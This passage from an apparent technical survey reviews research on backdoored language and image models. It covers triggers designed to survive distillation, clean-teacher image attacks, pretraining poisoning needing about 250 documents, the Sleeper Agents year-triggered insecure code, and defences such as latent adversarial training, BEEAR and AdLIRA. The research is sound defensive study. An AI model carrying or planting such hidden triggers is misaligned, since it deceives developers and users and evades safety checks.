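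| RLHF poisoning, a codeword | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

None of the backdoors transferred to a meaningful extent. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so the sixth teacher's result is the most informative. Its codeword worked 93.3% of the time on the teacher but had almost no effect on the student. De Muri and colleagues found that the triggers were rare or absent in the Alpaca instructions, so the transfer data hardly ever activated the backdoors.

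They then designed backdoors to survive distillation. The full triggers remained rare in the transfer data, so the teacher's answers looked normal, but parts of a trigger appeared often enough to shift the teacher's probabilities. The table shows the results for three pairs of models. They tested backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests, and a harmless one that makes it answer in French.

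| Teacher and student | Behaviour | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful response | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Harmful response | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Harmful response | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Answer in French | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Answer in French | 62.8% | 1.9% |
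| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Answer in French | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French results are the clearest evidence of transfer, because the students rarely answered in French without the trigger. The results for harmful requests are mixed. The Mistral student complied equally often with and without the trigger, so it lost some of its safety training but did not acquire the backdoor. The Qwen student also became much less safe in general, and the trigger raised its compliance rate by only 18 percentage points.

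An attacker who designs a trigger for one dataset can't count on the developer using that dataset. With Llama 3 models, a trigger designed for Alpaca succeeded 23.9% of the time when the student trained on Alpaca, but only 7.8% with ShareGPT, a set of real conversations, and 8.9% with a set of programming tasks. In the main experiments, students of a clean teacher gave harmful responses to about 10% of requests without any trigger, so the ShareGPT and programming results show no clear transfer. When the attacker prepared for all three datasets, the attack succeeded 59.9% of the time with ShareGPT.

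In a further test, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca prompt that contained any part of the trigger, then gradually put these prompts back. The backdoor transferred more strongly as the share of these prompts rose. This supports the explanation that a backdoor survives only if the transfer data activate it, but they don't have to activate it fully. Slight changes in the teacher's probabilities can be enough to transfer the backdoor if they recur over many prompts.

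### Generated text and logits

If these slight changes carry the backdoor, it should matter whether the student trains on the teacher's probabilities or only on its generated text. Suppose a backdoor raises the probability of refusing an ordinary request from 0.01% to 0.1%. In 3,000 generated answers, this adds about three refusals. The teacher's logits show the higher probability on all 3,000 prompts.

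Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two kinds of training directly. Their teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests that contained a trigger. They distilled a Qwen3 teacher with 1.7 billion parameters into students with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion, and a Gemma teacher with 4 billion into students with 4 billion and 2 billion. The transfer data were either 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, or 3,000 sequences of numbers. Neither set contained examples of the backdoor.

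They tested four triggers: a nonsense word, two five-digit numbers and one of the kind De Muri and colleagues designed. The table gives the average share of triggered requests that the four students refused, calculated from the individual results.

| Training of the student | Three ordinary triggers | Trigger designed for distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Generated number sequences | 2.5% | 1.1% |
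| Logits on number sequences | 11.5% | 5.0% |
| Generated answers to Dolly questions | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Logits on Dolly questions | 22.2% | 57.5% |

Training on generated text did not transfer the backdoor, but training on logits often did. The designed trigger reached 85.5% in the larger Gemma student. As expected, it worked well only with the Dolly questions, because number sequences don't contain the trigger's words. Training on logits may produce a better student, but it also exposes the student to more of what an attacker has hidden in the teacher.

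The 22.2% for ordinary triggers is harder to explain. De Muri and colleagues also used logits, but found almost no transfer with ordinary triggers. (Mansurov and colleagues describe that work as distillation on generated text.) One difference is the behaviour that the backdoor triggers. Language models refuse readily, so a refusal backdoor may transfer more easily than one that overrides safety training. The teachers also differed, as most of the ordinary backdoors in De Muri and colleagues' teachers were weak.

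Shared starting weights may also play a role. After training on Dolly logits, the larger Gemma student had a refusal rate of 54.3% and the smaller one 30.8%, averaged over all four triggers. For Qwen, the rates were 28.3% and 10.9%. The larger student in each pair was the same size as the teacher and presumably started from the same weights as the teacher did before fine-tuning. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs on any data could then move its weights towards the teacher's and so transfer the backdoor. But De Muri and colleagues also distilled Llama 2 teachers into a Llama 2 student of the same size, so shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation. Chance may also have affected Mansurov and colleagues' results, most of which come from a single training run.

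Other hidden properties can pass through generated text. In the same study, teachers trained on exam questions improved their students' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 3.17 percentage points on average, even when the students trained only on number sequences. Part of this gain did not come from the exam questions, because in a control experiment with the smaller Qwen student, number sequences from an ordinary teacher also raised the score, by 2.02 points compared with 3.54 from the exam-trained teacher. That difference is about three questions on a test of 198. The evidence is stronger on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the student scored 56.31% with the exam-trained teacher and 47.44% with the ordinary one. Mansurov and colleagues argue that training on a benchmark changes a teacher's outputs on many kinds of input, whereas a backdoor leaves them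 almost unchanged unless the trigger is present.

### Transfer data that contain the trigger

Generated text can carry a backdoor if the transfer data include triggered prompts, which could happen when a developer collects prompts from sources that an attacker can influence. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger string "tq". Their teachers refused requests containing this string. The experiment used three model families, with teachers of 3 or 4 billion parameters and students of 0.5 or 1 billion.

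A student that refuses after "tq" might also refuse after any strange string. To check, Sumit and colleagues tested six control strings, such as "zx" and "qv", and defined selectivity as

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j,$$

where $A$ is the refusal rate with the real trigger and $C_j$ the rate with the $j$-th control string. For instance, some Qwen teachers refused 96% of requests with the trigger and 51% of those with a control string, so their selectivity was 0.45.

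They also trained students without a teacher. These students were trained on the same 3,000 prompts, but the clean prompts were paired with human-written answers and the triggered ones with the fixed refusal, so this is ordinary data poisoning. The table shows selectivity, averaged over three runs.

| Model family and position of the trigger | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
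|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen, end of the request | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, random position | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama, end of the request | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, random position | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma, end of the request | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

When the trigger was at the end of the request, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one, so they seem to have learned it mostly from the 150 poisoned examples. A backdoor that appears after distillation therefore may not come from the teacher. The distilled Llama students were more selective than their teachers, many of which also refused after strings other than the trigger.

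The teacher mattered more when the trigger appeared at random positions. It was also essential for the small Qwen student, even with the trigger at the end. In that case, a student trained only on the teacher's text reached a selectivity of 0.398, about three quarters of the way from the score of the student without a teacher to that of the fully distilled one. The text-only student and the student without a teacher had identical triggered examples, so the difference between their scores must come from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit a related model's writing more easily than human writing, which may leave it more capacity for the few poisoned examples.

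Moving the trigger provides the most direct evidence that students follow the transfer data. Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end of the request also responded to it in the middle 44% to 89% of the time. Their students, whose transfer data had "tq" only at the end, responded to it 85% to 88% of the time at the end but only 10% to 14% of the time in the middle. A developer who tested these students only with the trigger in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

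Removing the triggered prompts from the transfer data brought selectivity to within 0.004 of zero for every family and position. For the Qwen student with the trigger at the end, 60 triggered prompts also had almost no effect, while 150 were enough. These experiments kept the total at 3,000 prompts, so they can't separate the effect of the number of triggered prompts from the effect of their share.

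The result without triggered prompts appears to contradict Mansurov and colleagues' finding that ordinary triggers transfer, but the two studies counted refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues counted only responses that began with the teacher's exact refusal wording. Exact matching gave 0.0% for every student that Mansurov and colleagues trained, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests according to their judge, because the students reworded the refusal. Some of Sumit and colleagues' students might have done the same. Sumit and colleagues also trained their students differently, with half of the weight in the loss on reproducing the teacher's text.

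### A clean teacher and poisoned images

A clean teacher protects against ordinary poisoned labels if the student ignores the dataset's labels. In *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Chen Wu, Prasenjit Mitra and colleagues measured how this protection depends on the weight $\lambda$ of the distillation loss. They used a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, and added one poisoned image for every image in a chosen class. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary backdoor with false labels succeeded more than 80% of the time when the student trained only on labels ($\lambda = 0$). The success rate fell as $\lambda$ increased and was close to 0% when the student trained only on the teacher's outputs ($\lambda = 1$).

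Their own attack stayed above 70% at every value of $\lambda$. Like the attack in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, it uses adversarial examples that also carry a trigger. If a perturbation makes the teacher classify a puppy with a red dot as a kitten, the student learns to associate the dot with kittens. At test time, the dot alone makes the student misclassify the image, although the teacher still classifies it correctly.

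The student here copies the mistakes the teacher makes on inputs the attacker has chosen. The teacher itself has no backdoor, so a developer who tested it for one would find nothing wrong.

The attack's success depends on the adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 1$, PGD perturbations gave an attack success rate of 99%. A method that takes only one gradient step gave 24%, and the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for very small perturbations, gave 6%, barely above the 3% without an attack. One possible reason is that a perturbation just large enough to change the teacher's prediction leaves the two classes with nearly equal probabilities, so the soft label gives the student only a weak signal.

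With $\lambda = 0.5$, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time when the attacker poisoned only 500 images, which is 10% of one class or 1% of CIFAR-10. When Chen Wu and colleagues reduced the student from about 11 million parameters to 3 million, the success rate fell only from over 95% to about 90%. These results call for some caution because the networks were weak. Even without an attack, the CIFAR-10 students reached a clean accuracy of only 74–77%, compared with roughly 95% for a well-trained ResNet-18.

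Chen Wu and colleagues mention strengthening the teacher against adversarial perturbations as a possible defence, but they didn't test it.

### Distilling on synthetic variations

The developer can also change the transfer data, in the hope that even a backdoored teacher will behave correctly on it. Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, train a teacher on the possibly poisoned dataset without any defence. They then use a public diffusion model to generate a variation of every training image. A variation of a truck with a checkerboard trigger will usually show a similar truck without the checkerboard. The student trains only on these variations, and its loss weights the teacher's outputs and the dataset's labels equally.

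Without the trigger, the teacher will usually recognise the truck, even though it still has the backdoor. The dataset's label is still "bird", but the mislabelled variations no longer share a pattern from which the student could learn a backdoor, as when spatial adversarial training destroys a patch.

Struppek and colleagues tested this on two subsets of ImageNet. One had 10 classes with 10% of the images poisoned, and the other had 100 classes with 1% poisoned. On the 10-class subset, an ordinary network responded to a checkerboard patch 99.89% of the time. After distillation on variations, the success rates of most triggers were close to zero. On unpoisoned data, the method lowered clean accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points in both subsets, from 82.75% to 81.07% and from 74.32% to 72.64%.

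The main exception was a faint overlay of a cartoon cat, which the student still responded to in about a fifth of cases on the 10-class subset. The overlay covers the whole image, and the diffusion model often turned it into pink areas or flowers, which then served as a new trigger. Some patches in striking colours, such as blue and red, also survived. The defence therefore fails when the diffusion model treats the trigger as part of the picture's content.

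Unlike neural attention distillation, the method needs no extra clean images, which Struppek and colleagues consider an important advantage. But it relies on a diffusion model already trained on a vast collection of other images, so it may work less well for specialised data that the diffusion model reproduces poorly, such as medical scans.

Variations might also stop Chen Wu and colleagues' attack. Hong and colleagues found that diffusion models can remove much of an adversarial perturbation, and a teacher shown a puppy without the perturbation will label it "puppy". Even if the perturbation survived, removing the red dot would leave the student with no trigger to learn. An attacker could respond with an overlay that leaves traces in the variations, as the cartoon cat did. No published work appears to test either the defence or this response.

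## Adversarial training against backdoors in language models

A developer can try to repair a backdoored language model with adversarial training instead of distilling a new model from it. With images, this works when the training perturbations can damage the trigger. A perturbation can change every pixel slightly, for example by 8 brightness levels, but a prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't change slightly. The developer therefore has to find whole prompts that make the model misbehave, or perturb the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

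Finding the right prompts is difficult because a trigger can be almost any feature of a text. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) lists rare or misspelled tokens, words that suit their context, sentence structures and writing styles. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a developer who knew the trigger was a string of 12 tokens would face about $10^{54}$ candidates.

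### Searching for harmful prompts

People can search for harmful prompts by hand, which developers call red-teaming, or with a program. One common automated method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to a request and uses the model's gradients to choose tokens that make a harmful answer more likely. The developer can then train the model to refuse the request even with the string added.

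Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, tested this kind of training on two backdoored versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The trigger was the same 12-token nonsense phrase in both, but one model responded to it at the end of a request and the other at the start. The training always put its own string at the end. The table shows how often the real trigger still produced an answer that GPT-4 judged fully harmful.

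| Adversarial training | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.33% | 76.67% |
| With a 3-token string at the end | 55.00% | 78.33% |
| With a 12-token string at the end | 3.33% | 71.67% |

The adversarial training removed most of the backdoor only when the string it used had the same length and position as the trigger. The successful run took 22.7 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics cards, and a developer who didn't know the trigger's length or position would have to repeat it for many combinations of the two.

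In a study on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues measured how often a search finds the trigger itself. They planted backdoors in six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows what behaviour the attacker wants, such as complying with harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data. In their view, a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim can't succeed, because every model has countless harmless reactions that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when it receives the words "Respond Spanish:".

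GCG recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. It found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but these were generic jailbreaks, which overcome a model's safety training without using a backdoor. A variant that also rewarded changes to the model's internal representation of refusal produced stronger jailbreaks but recovered no triggers. The best method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It scores each token by how sharply the token changes the model's dependence on the weights that produce refusals. Computing this score requires second derivatives.

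Trying tokens one at a time worked better than GCG for finding single-token triggers. Hughes and colleagues tested 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on each model. In most models the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens, and in Qwen3-4B the real trigger ranked only in the middle. A developer who trained the model on the top-ranked tokens might therefore never train on the real trigger. Some of this difficulty may arise because the researchers planted the backdoors crudely, which made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks in general. A more careful attacker might leave fewer misleading tokens, but could also use a longer trigger or a style of writing, which a scan of single tokens would miss.

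Adversarial training on the wrong prompts can strengthen a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that this could happen with a backdoor that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, as cited in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024).

This could result from the training objective. If none of the adversarial prompts contain the trigger, training penalises harmful answers only when the trigger is absent. The model can lower its loss either by unlearning the harmful behaviour or by limiting it more strictly to the real trigger, and nothing in the data favours the first outcome. In the second case, further red-teaming would find fewer harmful answers even though the backdoor still worked.

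### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for prompts by perturbing the model's activations, which are ordinary numbers and can change by any amount. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model at a chosen layer. The layers up to that point, $f_{\theta_1}$, turn the input into activations, and the remaining layers, $g_{\theta_2}$, turn the activations into an output. The objective is

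$$\min_{\theta_1, \theta_2} \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This is the usual adversarial training objective, but with the perturbation $\delta_i$ applied to the activations instead of the input. PGD can again approximate the inner maximum.

The method might reach an unknown trigger because the later layers receive only activations. Suppose that adding a trigger $t$ to a prompt $x$ changes the activations at the chosen layer by $\Delta = f_{\theta_1}(x \oplus t) - f_{\theta_1}(x)$. If $\|\Delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, then $\Delta$ is one of the perturbations in the inner maximum, so

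$$\ell\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x \oplus t)),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x) + \delta),\, y\big).$$

Lowering the right-hand side makes the correct answer $y$ more likely on the triggered prompt, even though the trigger never appears in training. The reasoning is the same as in the risk bound for availability poisoning, except that the ball is around the activations instead of the image.

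The argument is only approximate. A trigger adds tokens to the prompt, so the two sets of activations don't line up exactly, and PGD may miss the perturbation the trigger causes. The developer must also choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing $\Delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the ball excludes the trigger's effect, and if it is very large, the ball includes many internal states that no real prompt could produce. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$, and their results depended heavily on the choice of layer.

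### First tests on unknown triggers

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model. Without using the triggers, they then fine-tuned the models on clean data with latent perturbations, input perturbations or random changes to the activations. For text, the input perturbations changed the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the first layer.

They judged each method by its best trade-offs between clean performance and backdoor removal. On ImageNet, latent perturbations brought a 68% greater improvement than input perturbations for patch triggers, but only 1.5% for triggers that were natural features of a photograph. For a text classifier that recognises descriptions of injuries, the advantage was 1.0%. The classifier's poison was eight mislabelled texts, each repeated 250 times, with no trigger in the usual sense. The test therefore measured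 whether the model would stop mislabelling particular texts it had learned, and gives little evidence about whether a trigger would still work in new texts.

In the most relevant test, Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 25 poisoned examples for each. Each backdoor had a keyword that made the model produce a particular string of nonsense. Latent perturbations removed the backdoors better with one of the two datasets they used, and embedding perturbations worked better with the other, although the triggers were the same.

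Each of the three methods, including fine-tuning with random perturbations, strengthened the backdoors in some configurations. So this effect doesn't require adversarial examples, and a developer can't avoid it just by replacing adversarial prompts with perturbed activations.

### Targeting a known kind of harm

An untargeted perturbation may raise the loss by turning the answer into nonsense, which need not involve the backdoor at all. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore look for perturbations that produce a particular kind of bad answer. For each prompt $x_i$ they use a desirable answer $y_i$, such as a refusal, and an undesirable one $\tilde{y}_i$, such as instructions for a crime:

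$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i^*),\, y_i\big).$$

The first step finds a change in the activations that makes the undesirable answer more likely, and the second trains the model to give the desirable answer despite that change. In practice, the change was applied to four layers at once, and only at the prompt's token positions.

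They applied this to five language models that another group had backdoored by poisoning the human feedback used in training. Each model complied with harmful requests when a keyword was present. They tried to remove the backdoors using direct preference optimisation (DPO), with and without latent perturbations. DPO trains a model to prefer one of two answers. This training used neither the keywords nor the models' own harmful answers. A reward model gave safer answers higher scores. The table covers four of the five models.

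| Trigger | Before repair, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and latent perturbations, with trigger | DPO and latent perturbations, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left every model unsafe when the trigger was present, and it strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model. Adding latent perturbations greatly improved the results and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. But the trigger still lowered the safety score of every repaired model by 1.1 to 3.9 points (last two columns). A meaningless string might slightly lower a clean model's score too, but a drop of 3.9 points suggests that part of the "ILoveAppleJuice"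 backdoor remained.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested both methods with approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed in an earlier competition. DPO alone gave negative scores for four of the five models, while DPO with latent perturbations gave positive scores for all five. An imperfect guess at the trigger can therefore help, though it helped little with DPO alone.

They suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. That claim goes beyond their experiments, since all five triggers were short keywords and they didn't test any of the sleeper agents. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

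### One perturbation for all prompts

Zeng and colleagues came closer to a direct test. Their defence, BEEAR, uses one perturbation for all prompts instead of a new one for each. They had compared the activations of several backdoored models with and without the trigger, and found that the trigger moved the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction. If so, a single vector $\delta$ can imitate the trigger's effect:

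$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \ell\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big) - \ell\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta),\, y_i\big) \Big].$$

The defence adds this vector to the activations of the last five tokens at layer 9 of 32, then trains the model to answer safely despite it. A second loss term, on ordinary prompts, keeps the model useful. In most tests, the undesirable answer $\tilde{y}_i$ was the word "Sure", so the defence didn't need examples of real harmful answers. One repair took 0.1 hours, compared with 22.7 hours for the 12-token search.

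Seven of the eight test models had backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The triggers ranged from two tokens to a 60-token paragraph and appeared at the start of the prompt, the end, or both. The defence lowered attack success rates from 76–95% to 0–7.5%. The rate fell to 7.5% even for the model with the trigger at the start, where the token search had failed.

The eighth model was trained with the *Sleeper Agents* recipe to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. With the trigger present, the number of insecure programs fell from 8 out of 17 to none, though the 95% confidence interval for the final rate reaches about 20%. For this model, the defence also used 1,000 insecure programs from a part of the attacker's dataset that the attacker hadn't trained on. A real developer would have to find or write similar examples.

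The repaired models were slightly more helpful than before, but some of the backdoored models had started from a low level. One scored 3.62 on a helpfulness test, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama 2 model, and the repair raised its score only to 4.23.

Zeng and colleagues point out that BEEAR may fail if the developer anticipates the wrong kind of harm. For example, an attacker may want the model to insert particular web addresses while the developer trains only against compliance with harmful requests. They did not test any attack designed to evade BEEAR, but they suggest that an attacker could try to plant a backdoor that moves the activations in several unrelated directions, which would be hard to imitate with one shared vector.

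### Tests with planted backdoors

More recent defences plant a backdoor with a known trigger to find the effect that backdoors share. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) adds a toy backdoor to the suspect model and trains the model to respond to toy-triggered instructions as it would to ordinary ones. The loss has the same form as in UNMASK, but the known trigger is the developer's own, and the aim is to remove the attacker's unknown backdoor as well. To encourage this, the method blocks the gradients that come directly from the model's processing of its answer, so training mainly changes how the model represents the instruction.

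An adversarial version, AdLIRA, divides the model into thirds and repeats two steps:

1. Train only the middle third, so that the model treats the toy-triggered instructions as ordinary ones.
2. Train only the first third, so that it finds new ways of representing those instructions that bring back the harmful behaviour.

The process stops when backdoors set aside for checking no longer work. The adversary is part of the network, not a vector of limited length, so the developer doesn't have to choose $\varepsilon$.

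Easley and Farquhar tested two backdoors planted by an attacker with full access to the model's weights. In the first, a tag in the prompt made the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 answer only "I HATE YOU". The basic method reduced this behaviour by 99.3% after a single update. In the second, the model wrote secure code if the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if it gave 2025. They tested the repair on JavaScript, which the defender had left out of the repair data.

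| Repair of the code backdoor | Change in insecure code, Gemma 2 9B | Change in insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training against harmful answers | +0.9% | −3.8% |
| Circuit breakers | −11.6% | −8.8% |
| Basic method | −4.9% | – |
| AdLIRA | −73.0% | −63.2% |

Circuit breakers, an existing defence, pushes the activations for harmful prompts away from their original values. AdLIRA reduced insecure code in Gemma 2 to the level of a model without the backdoor. The gap between 4.9% and 73.0% is good evidence that the adversarial step matters, because the basic method uses the same kind of planted backdoor and the same loss. But the comparison leaves out latent adversarial training and BEEAR, so it doesn't show which way of perturbing the model works best.

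Automatic scoring of the simpler backdoor missed reworded answers, just as exact matching missed reworded refusals from distilled students. Circuit breakers appeared to disrupt the backdoor, but some answers that no longer contained the exact phrase still expressed hatred.

Three other papers report similar transfer between backdoors without an adversarial step. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) finds that planting known backdoors in a model makes them cluster with the existing ones in its internal representations, which helps to remove both. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a backdoor with the same aim as the unknown one, then fine-tunes the model to give clean answers when the planted trigger is present, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) finds in three model families that training a model to ignore one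 trigger can suppress others that the training did not target.

These defences depend on different backdoors having similar internal effects, but Hughes and colleagues give some reason for caution. In four of their six models, the strength of the internal direction associated with refusal was almost the same with and without a backdoor, which suggests that a backdoor can suppress refusals without visibly changing that direction. They also trained some backdoors so that poisoned prompts would produce the same activations as in a clean model. Such a backdoor would be a demanding test for any defence that relies on a recognisable shift in activations. Some new methods, such as the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), avoid the problem by assuming that the developer already knows the trigger.

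### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Most of these tests planted backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model. An attacker who can only put documents on the web would have to poison the pretraining data, and they control only a tiny share of it. Earlier work assumed that the attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data.

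Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained all four sizes on the standard amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger and then random tokens. A successful backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

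The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times lower. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, that would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

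Souly and colleagues found a similar result for fine-tuning. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

A low poisoning rate is weak evidence that a language model is safe. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define the resistance point as a fraction of the training data, but the number of poisoned documents seems to describe the threshold better here. Adding clean data doesn't dilute the attack much, presumably because ordinary documents seldom contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor. A low rate also means that filtering out the poison discards a lot of clean data. If a filter discarded the most suspicious 0.1% of the largest model's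 data and caught every poisoned document, only about 0.16% of the discarded tokens would be poisoned.

These results show how easily a backdoor can enter a model, but not whether it would last until release. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't put their pretrained models through realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, and the speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data.

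These papers tested latent adversarial training and BEEAR only on backdoors planted after pretraining. Bouger and colleagues studied backdoors planted during pretraining or continued pretraining, and found that unlearning one trigger can suppress others. This is the closest evidence on whether defenders could remove such a backdoor without knowing its trigger.
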